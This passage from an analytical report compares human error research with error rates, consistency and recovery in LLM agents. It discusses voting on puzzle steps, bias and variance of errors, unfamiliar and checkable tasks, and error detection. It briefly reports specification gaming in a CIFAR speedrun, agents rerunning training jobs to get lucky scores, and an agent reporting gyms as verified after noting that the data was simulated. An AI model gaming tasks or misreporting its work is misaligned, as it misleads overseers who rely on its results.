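Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. This may be because their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards success at a task, instead of likely continuations of a text, may also have helped. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not remove self-conditioning.

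Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could sum no more than six words. The table shows the results for four models that reasoned first. The last column estimates the error rate per word, using the horizon formula with *s* = 0.8.

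| Model | Longest list | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

All four rates fall within HEART's range for a completely familiar task, and GPT-5's is about a quarter of the nominal human figure of 1 in 2,500. These were leading models in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But the comparison with people is loose, because HEART's figures are for whole tasks, not single additions, and a model can correct itself in its reasoning before it answers. A long sum is also easy to break into parts, unlike a job where each step depends on the last.

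The results suggest that "routine" means something different for these models. Unlike a practised person, they were reliable at simple steps only when they worked through them in writing. When they had to respond without reasoning first, even very large models failed after a few steps.

### A million moves without an error

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would ruin a long enough task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this problem by holding a vote at every step. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another by way of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

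The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which, unlike GPT-5, does not reason before answering. It made roughly one error per 1,000 moves. By the horizon formula, it would have had only an even chance of reaching move 693 without an error. The researchers supplied the strategy and used a fresh query for each move. Each query contained the current position and the previous move but no earlier moves, so the model never saw a growing list of its own errors.

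For each move, the system repeated the query until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If *p* is the chance that a single answer is right, the right answer then wins the vote with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*) / *p*]^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the risk of failure over the whole puzzle is about 0.1 per cent. The system completed all the moves without an error.

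In HEART, a lack of independent checking at most triples a person's error rate, whereas the votes cut the model's by a factor of about a million. One reason may be that human checks are rarely so independent. A colleague who checks a calculation has often already seen the answer, while a harness can restart a model from the same position any number of times.

The calculation works only if repeated answers to the same query don't tend to share the same error. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong. Bad formatting was often a sign that the decision itself was unsound, rather than a slip in writing down a sound one.

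Some moves were still harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system completed the task because the right answer eventually won the vote even on these moves.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting makes things worse if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. When *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins with probability 0.23 for *k* = 3 and less than 0.02 for *k* = 10. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps where a wrong answer is more likely in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row has *n* red checkers at one end, *n* blue ones at the other and an empty cell between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour. The goal is to swap the two colours, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

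As in the Hanoi study, the prompt gave the strategy and each move had its own query. The models almost never erred on most moves, but on a few the probability of error was above 0.5. This happened with o4-mini in puzzles with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and with GPT-5.2 in puzzles with 15.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | Solved with voting (%) | Solved with LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
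| 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-5.2's results depended on whether a puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong. It failed every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved nearly every one with 16, which could not have happened if errors had simply accumulated with length.

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few hard steps. Suppose a task has 99 steps that a model always gets right and one that it gets wrong nine times in ten. The average error rate is 0.9 per cent, so the formula predicts that the model will complete the task about 40 per cent of the time, but it will succeed only 10 per cent of the time. The formula overestimates the success of a model with hard steps because, for any given average, the chance of completing a task is highest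 when the errors are spread evenly.

The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so a person would have trouble predicting them from the puzzle alone, whereas an engineer can often see that two identical switches will cause trouble. But a second model might get a move right where the first keeps failing, which is why Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models.

Their own solution, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves at a time when the votes on a single move disagree. LEAD then combines predictions that started from the current position with ones that started a move earlier. In the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when its prediction started at that move, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. However, on most of GPT-5.2's puzzles, LEAD used about five times as many tokens as voting.

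### Can a repeatable error be a slip?

Pushkin and Abbé separated choosing a move from carrying it out, which here meant writing down the resulting row. In Checkers Jumping, most of o4-mini's errors were in carrying out the move. On its hardest moves, it typically left one red checker out of a long unbroken block, making the new row too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These errors resemble slips because the chosen move was right and only its result was recorded incorrectly, but they recurred at the same place, whereas people tend to think of slips as one-off accidents.

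The definition of a slip does not depend on how often it happens. A driver who means to go to the fish shop could take the habitual road home every Friday, and each time would be a slip. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* treats the situation as at least as important as a person's state of mind in triggering and shaping an error. For a language model, a long block of identical letters may be a situation that triggers errors. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they have not tested this.

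However, someone who gets an action wrong every time may be unable to do it. A beginner at the piano who misses the same chord at every attempt has not slipped, because they have no practised skill to depart from. To tell a slip from a lack of ability, researchers can check whether the model can carry out the step under slightly different conditions. GPT-5.2 recorded its hardest move correctly when it started a few moves earlier, so its errors on that move are better described as slips.

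The Tower of Hanoi gave nearly the opposite result. o4-mini's errors there came mainly from choosing the wrong move, although the prompt stated the strategy. Most were probably rule-based mistakes of the kind where someone fails to apply a good rule, though a few may have come from misreading the position. The errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. Across the two puzzles, the scattered errors were mostly mistakes and the repeatable ones mostly slips, so someone who used repeatability to tell slips from mistakes would have misclassified most of the errors in both.

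### Erratic and systematic errors

Statisticians distinguish error that repeats from error that varies between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally ran a model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run.

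Error = Bias² + Variance

One of their measures was which automated tests an agent's code passed. Take a single test that the agent passes with probability *q*, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The parts are then:

Bias² = (1 − *q*)²

Variance = *q* × (1 − *q*)

Error = 1 − *q*

Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". On a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the success rate, *q*. If an agent fails the test nine times in ten, its error of 0.9 consists of 0.81 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so variance accounts for 10 per cent. If it fails once in ten, variance accounts for 90 per cent. A rare failure on such a test therefore counts as mostly erratic, whatever caused it.

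The measure is more informative when there are several ways to be wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, while one that scatters its answers has high variance. For these questions, the researchers used a version of the bias-variance split based on the probabilities the model gives each option.

Across the models the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern held between longer and shorter runs on the same task, even though the two groups had similar success rates, so the tendency of harder tasks to need longer runs doesn't explain it alone. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones were less erratic on easy questions but as erratic or more so on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was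 noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. This explains why voting worked for the Tower of Hanoi and failed on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. They add that averaging is often impractical once an agent acts in the world, because it can't return to an earlier state and retry. For example, a harness can take a vote on a command to delete a file, but only before running it.

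Bias and variance describe how results differ over many runs, whereas a slip or mistake is defined by how an action relates to a plan in a single run. The two distinctions therefore do not correspond, and both slips and mistakes can be erratic or systematic, as these examples from the date-test job and the checkers puzzle show.

| Error | Erratic | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent edits the wrong `dates.py` in one run out of fifty | The model leaves a checker out of the same long block nearly every time |
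| Mistake | The agent blames public holidays in one run and leap years in the next | The agent applies the time-zone fix in every run |

In Reason's account of people, slips take more predictable forms than knowledge-based mistakes do, so slips can't simply be paired with variance there either. The timing of a slip may still be largely random.

To fix an agent's error, an investigator therefore needs to repeat the run as well as read the trajectory. Voting could help with either of the erratic errors in the table, but it would only confirm the systematic ones. Writing the row more clearly might be enough to fix the missing checker. Correcting the repeated time-zone fix would require an exception to the rule, or a reason for the agent to read the calendar library first.

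## How agents fare on unfamiliar problems

HEART estimates that people err more than half the time when they have to rush a totally unfamiliar task. The usual explanation is that no stored rule fits, so they must rely on knowledge-based reasoning, which is slow and error-prone because working memory holds only a little of the problem at once. Agents reason too, so they should also fail most often on problems that are new to them.

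This conclusion follows only if agents' reasoning has the same limits as people's. Testing it requires knowing which problems are new to an agent, and these may not be the ones that are new to people.

### Does agents' reasoning have the same limits?

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. Models tended to write longer reasoning on the problems that people took longer to answer. But slow reasoning is less of a problem for a model than for a nuclear operator with 79 seconds to act. A harness can let a model write at length or run many copies at once, and the main cost is money.

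The models in the running-sum experiments needed written reasoning even for simple additions, so a model that writes out its reasoning also hasn't necessarily moved beyond routine work.

An agent's closest equivalent to working memory is whatever the harness keeps in the prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how much this matters with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model could still see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

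OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model wrote only a sixth as much. A shortage of memory therefore hurts an agent on unfamiliar problems, as the argument assumes. But OpenAI could relieve the shortage by changing software, which nobody can do for a person. The model still scored far below 100 per cent, so memory wasn't its only difficulty.

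### What makes a problem unfamiliar to a model

A person becomes familiar with a kind of problem through practice, and a model through exposure to it in training. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then usually on tasks where they reward success. Outsiders seldom know exactly what either stage contained.

A problem can also be new in one respect and familiar in another. The invoicing program in the date-test job may be private, so its code would not be in any model's training data, but dates that are one day off are common in the training data of every model. An unsolved mathematical problem has no published solution, but textbooks explain its terms and many of the techniques that a solution might use. "Unfamiliar" could mean that the wording is new, that the type of problem is new or that no known method works. Only the last is close to what Rasmussen meant by knowledge-based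 performance.

People and models practise different things, so what people find hard is a poor guide to what is new to a model, though people tend to rely on it. A child learns to count objects by looking at them and picking them up, and most of that practice leaves no text for a model to learn from. But a proof technique that takes a student years to master may appear in thousands of documents.

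However, the evidence is mixed on whether people and models find the same problems hard. In the coloured-grid study by LeGris and colleagues, they found different puzzles hard. But on the 160 explanation problems, their success rates correlated at 0.668 after controlling for prompt length. People were right 48.7 per cent of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, compared with 84.6 per cent on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved. This correlation still leaves more than half of the variation between problems unexplained. Human difficulty predicts model difficulty fairly well for some kinds of problem but badly for others, and a user may not know which kind they have.

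Another model's results may be a better guide to where a model will succeed or fail. *CogGym* (2026), which runs published psychology experiments on models, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. It counted a model as successful when its judgments matched people's, which aren't always right.

### Hard problems solved and easy ones missed

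In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

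Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so nobody had a stored rule for it. Claude's help in proving it suggests that agents don't simply do worse as problems become less familiar, though Claude did not work alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

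ARC-AGI-3 scores have also risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, before OpenAI's changes. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

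Models may have become much better at learning new games in those eight months. Or the games may have become more familiar, because developers could train models on the public games or similar ones. Either way, a very low score on an unfamiliar task was a poor predictor of how well agents would do by the end of the year.

Models still fail at tasks that most people find trivial. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

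Much of this fall is arithmetic. A model that gets 97 per cent of its answers right, and whose errors are independent, will get four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The questions were also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The result shows that models have gaps in what they can do reliably, but not how common those gaps are in everyday work.

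Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Counting mugs is skill-based for a person, who sees the answer almost at once, but a model that has to reason its way through the picture lacks that skill.

### Failed attempts behind a solved problem

The mathematical results count against the human pattern less than they first seem to, because a computer could check the answers. An agent writing in Lean can try a step, have it rejected and try something else, as often as its developer will pay for. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

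*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

An agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 5,000 attempts. We can therefore infer almost nothing about its error rate per attempt from the fact that it found a correct solution.

Checking helps even more when an agent can check a proof in parts. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. It has practically no chance of getting the whole proof right without a checker, but a checker lets it retry each step until the step passes. Errors then don't build up as they do in the horizon formula, and the proof takes about 2,000 attempts in total.

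In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Most of their attempts could have failed without affecting the published proof.

HEART's figure for unfamiliar tasks is an error rate per attempt, so a fair comparison with people would have to include the agents' discarded work, even though mathematicians also discard drafts without making the final proof any worse. ARC-AGI-3 is probably better evidence here, because a run of a game includes the wasted moves, although a player can undo some of them.

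### Capability and consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate what an agent can do from how consistently it does it. They ran each task five times and measured the consistency of the outcomes as:

*C* = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

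Two hypothetical agents each succeed in 60 per cent of many independent runs over the same ten tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved at least once in five tries (%) | Tasks solved in all five tries (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves six tasks and never the other four | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Solves every task 60 per cent of the time | 99 | 8 | 0.04 |

With a reliable checker, the second agent is far more useful because it will solve nearly everything after a few tries. Without one, most people would prefer the first agent because they can learn which tasks not to give it. An ordinary benchmark would give both agents the same score.

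Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and customer service. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which suggests that their planning was less stable than their choice of tools.

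The assistant tasks came in three levels of difficulty, from simple look-ups to tasks that required several tools. As the tasks got harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others steadily less so. These results don't fit a single human-like gradient, but they don't rule one out, because a model that fails every hard task is perfectly consistent, and a task that needs more tools isn't necessarily less familiar.

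Newer models may be more consistent. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered 226 questions about changes in satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, never right on 20 and inconsistent on 13, so it failed every time on most of the questions it had trouble with. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weakest models tested, was inconsistent on 100. Rabanser and colleagues had found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The two studies' tasks and models differ too much to say which pattern is more typical.

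One run can also hide a large difference between two strong models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped. On repeated runs of one 25-problem set, Astra solved every problem every time, but Sol solved only 16 in all three runs.

### A training method that the models had not seen

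The strongest evidence that agents do badly on new problems comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a method for training language models. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

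Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol would have reached 35 per cent if the measure had ignored how much its method slowed training. Its small gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. People facing a new problem also tend to fall back on something familiar.

However, the agent was compared with a published success. Human researchers presumably try many training methods that don't work and rarely report them in papers. Comparing an agent's one project with the best result of many human projects makes the agent look worse, just as looking only at a finished proof makes an agent look better. It would be fairer to give the same task and budget to several human researchers.

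Owen and Bye also tested agents on a method that was no longer new to them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of them matched the original result. Familiarity may have helped Astra, although it was also a newer model. Not knowing the method can't have been the only obstacle, because the agents also had trouble making a known idea work.

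The first two agents made things worse by rerunning almost identical training jobs to get a better score by chance. Repeated attempts don't cause this problem in a mathematical proof, because Lean rejects a wrong step however many times an agent submits it. But a noisy measurement will eventually give a useless method a good score, so taking the best of many attempts selects for lucky results.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

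The quality of the check may therefore matter more than whether the problem is new. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested leading agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

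The gap also seems to affect routine jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Planning and design are not obscure subjects, but no program can reliably tell a good research plan from a poor one.

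Fable 5 did much better on a research task with a clear target. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to train a network to recognise small pictures with 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the best known time by 7.6 per cent, though people had to regrade the results because of attempts to game the task. The clear target may not explain the better result, because people had already worked on the problem, which also made it more familiar than inventing a new training method.

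Ease of checking and familiarity are generally hard to separate, because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Models can therefore practise such tasks far more than open-ended ones, and a new theorem may be closer to a model's training than an ordinary research plan. Familiarity may still matter a great deal for agents, even though the tasks familiar to them aren't the ones people would expect.

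Even when a problem has a clear right answer, something has to check the agent's answer while it works. The mug question has one correct answer, but a model that miscounts gets no error message before it replies.

### Cummings on what to automate

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Missy Cummings (2014) added expertise and uncertainty to Rasmussen's levels and used them to decide which work to give to machines. She argued that skill-based behaviour was the best candidate for automation, provided that the machine's sensors were good enough, and that rule-based and knowledge-based reasoning were less suitable. This is more cautious than the common idea that machines can handle skills and rules but not knowledge.

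The order of the levels does not fit language-model agents well. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while leading models were still making errors on pictures that a child could describe. But the condition about sensors looks sound, because most of the errors Kelly and colleagues found were perceptual. Alpöge's guidance also fits the view that people should stay involved in knowledge-based work, though it doesn't show that Claude would have failed without that guidance.

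Uncertainty also explains the 2026 results better than the levels do. A Lean proof follows fixed rules and either passes or fails, however new it is. A training experiment gives noisy results, and reviewers may disagree about a research plan. In the date-test job, correcting the unfamiliar calendar calculation is knowledge-based work, but the developer can safely let an agent try several fixes if the tests are good. Deciding which customers to tell about their wrong invoices may be routine for the company's staff, but no test can show whether the agent chose well.

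## Which errors are noticed and corrected

When an agent writes a proof in Lean, the checker rejects every wrong step, so the agent doesn't have to notice its own errors. In most other work, someone has to notice an error before anyone can fix it. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) lists three requirements for noticing one: feedback about an action or its result, an expectation of what it should be, and a way to compare the two.

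A person who slips usually has all of these. Someone who meant to cover the sugar bowl and sees the lid on the coffee cup can tell at once that something is wrong. Someone who makes a mistake has no such signal while the plan seems to be working. The traveller who chose the wrong train was on the 9.15, as she had intended, and had no reason to worry until later. Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed for long periods, as Reason observes in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. Lapses are hard to notice because a forgotten step involves no action and often leaves no visible result to compare with what the person expected.

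### How often people catch their own errors

In 1984 the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood asked 16 students to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. The students made 327 errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports how many errors of each type the students caught unprompted, and Alexander gives each type's share of the total.

| Type of error | Nearest class | Share of all errors (%) | Caught (%) |
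|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | Slip | 62 | 83 |
| Solution method | Rule-based mistake | 21 | 48 |
| Higher-level mathematics | Knowledge-based mistake | 5 | 25 |
| Skipped step | Lapse | 9 | 0 |

Alexander gives slightly different detection rates for the first two types, 87 and 52 per cent. With these rates, the table would give an overall rate of about 66 per cent, instead of about 63 per cent with Panko's. This is slightly closer to the 69 per cent that Alexander also reports. Both sets of rates put the types in the same order.

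The skipped steps show that people can miss errors of execution as well as errors of planning. The students noticed none of the steps they had skipped, so skipped steps made up 9 per cent of all errors but 29 per cent of those left at the end. Some of the skipped steps may have been mistakes, if the student didn't know that the step was necessary.

Allwood also recorded how the students noticed their errors. They caught 64 per cent of execution errors by suddenly recognising them, compared with 23 per cent of solution-method errors. Suspicion of an odd result exposed the two kinds at similar rates, 22 and 26 per cent respectively. Slips were therefore caught more often only because students recognised them immediately, which depends on knowing what one meant to do. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people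 caught 25 of 56 errors, most often because a calculation gave an extreme value.

People sometimes also notice mistakes about as often as slips. Alexander describes a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues in which 16 people looked things up in a database. In one set of tasks, they missed 16 per cent of their slips and lapses, 14 per cent of their rule-based mistakes and 18 per cent of their knowledge-based mistakes. In the other set, they missed 5, 6 and 32 per cent respectively. In both sets, they caught rule-based mistakes about as often as slips. A database quickly shows whether a search has found the right item, which may have exposed mistakes that would have stayed hidden in a statistics problem.

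*Human Error Types* gives average detection rates of 86 per cent at the skill-based level, 73 per cent at the rule-based level and 70 per cent at the knowledge-based level. The ranges overlap heavily, and the page doesn't identify the studies the figures come from. It also estimates that people detect and correct about 70, 50 and 25 per cent of errors at these levels. If both sets of figures are right, people correct about four-fifths of the skill-based errors they notice but only about a third of the knowledge-based ones. This is plausible, because someone who notices a mistyped digit usually knows the right one, while a doctor who realises that a diagnosis is wrong may not have a better one.

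Workplace reports are less complete, because people can only report errors that someone noticed. Alexander analysed incident reports from pilots and found few slips but many lapses and mistakes, most of which air traffic controllers had to point out. Alexander suggests that pilots correct most slips before they become worth reporting. Collections of failed agent runs may miss slips for the same reason.

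A 1962 hospital study shows how many errors such reports can leave out. An observer working for the researcher, Barker, recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, more than a third of them omitted doses. The nurses noticed none of the 93 errors. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 medication errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

### When an agent gets an error message

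According to *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), proofreaders catch 85 to 95 per cent of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther", but only about 70 per cent of those that happen to form another word. Similarly, an agent's harness normally rejects a malformed tool call but runs a well-formed but wrong one.

Some slips produce an error message and others don't, and the same is true of mistakes, as these examples from the date-test job show.

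| | Error message | No error message |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent leaves out a required argument | The agent edits the wrong `dates.py` |
| Mistake | The agent tries to open a file that it wrongly believes exists | The agent writes a correction for holidays that happens to make the test pass |

An agent may notice a mistake that causes an error message sooner than a slip that doesn't. Obstacles stop some human errors. In a diary study by Sellen, which Alexander summarises, 75 people recorded their everyday errors and how they found out about them. In 7.6 per cent of cases, something in the world prevented them from starting or continuing the wrong action, as when a key doesn't fit a lock. A developer can add many more such obstacles by having the harness check an agent's inputs.

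Such checks still let through a valid path to the wrong file. People catch most slips by seeing what they have done, so it might also help to show the agent the file name and changed lines after each edit. An agent that meant to change the billing file could then see that it had edited the shipping file. This wouldn't help an agent that believed the fault was in the shipping file, because the output would match its plan. Both remedies need testing on agents, which may not compare results with intentions as people do.

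### Repairs in failed runs

The pilot study by Qi and colleagues shows how often agents repair their errors, but only in failed runs. Three annotators examined 50 of these runs and found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical, and the researchers tracked what happened to the other 331.

| Outcome | Errors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the error | 205 | 61.9 |
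| The error persisted until the end of the run | 104 | 31.4 |
| The error stayed unrepaired but did no harm | 22 | 6.6 |

In one case, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but this did no harm because none of its later decisions depended on the count. Luck matters as well as attention, since the same error would have been serious if the task had been to report the number of results.

The repair rate falls to about 54 per cent if the 50 critical errors count as unrepaired. However, the sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent repaired what would have been its critical error and then completed the task. The rate across all runs could therefore be higher. The sample's rate isn't directly comparable with the 69 per cent of errors that Allwood's students caught, because that study did not select people who failed.

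Qi and colleagues don't break down the repairs by type of error. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, people corrected nearly all their slips but only about three-quarters of their false beliefs. Agents made too few slips for a similar comparison.

### Contrary evidence that agents did not use

Mistakes are hard to notice when the available evidence fits the plan, but agents also persist with a wrong belief when the trajectory already contains evidence against it. Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed the run with the renamed account, found such evidence in 68 of their 95 failed runs (72 per cent). In 32 runs, it appeared before the agent went wrong.

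In 60 of the 68 runs (88 per cent), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, however, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. That agent had already noticed the problem, so a more prominent warning might have made little difference.

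A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, most often by the agent that had made the error or the one coordinating the work. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, but none removed all of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was in a loop and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

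The way faults were selected helps explain why no response succeeded. For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, which would normally exclude any fault that an agent had fully removed. The sample also leaves out any runs in which an agent used contrary evidence and then succeeded. Ignoring contrary evidence was therefore common in the runs that failed, but the 88 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore it in general.

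The labels should also be treated with caution because Claude annotated all the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators. An annotator who knows that a run failed can also more easily see which observation should have mattered. Some agents had no chance to recover. More than half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness supplied an answer that no agent had written.

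In 56 of the study's runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so an agent returned to an earlier state would have repeated the error. Restoring the earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. A separate judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of runs, and checking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43 per cent. These figures are Claude's judgements from reading the trajectories, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with either safeguard.

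### Taking over after an error

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could recover from their own errors. The agents operated a computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and a calendar, through the screen and in most cases a command line. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents and found the root cause of each, defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. They then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent take over. They showed the agent its recent history but did not warn it that anything was wrong.

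The test set contains 2,250 such starting points. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six distances from the root cause. An agent counted as noticing the error if it said in its reasoning that something had gone wrong earlier, and as completing the task if at least one of three tries met every requirement.

| Agent | Noticed the error (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
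| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3 | 18.9–25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0 | 0–7.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5 | 7.4–23.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7 | 2.3–6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8 | 0–1.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1 | 0–0.9 |

The agents aren't directly comparable because each continued from its own failures. GPT 5.5 also failed so rarely that it accounts for only 69 of the starting points. Even so, noticing an error and recovering from it were clearly different abilities. At its best, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed errors more often than any other agent, but it completed far fewer tasks than Kimi-K3, which noticed the fewest.

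Within each agent's runs, noticing the error made little difference to success. On average, 15.6 per cent of individual runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2 per cent when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. The measure may understate how often agents noticed, because it covers only the first three passages of reasoning after the takeover.

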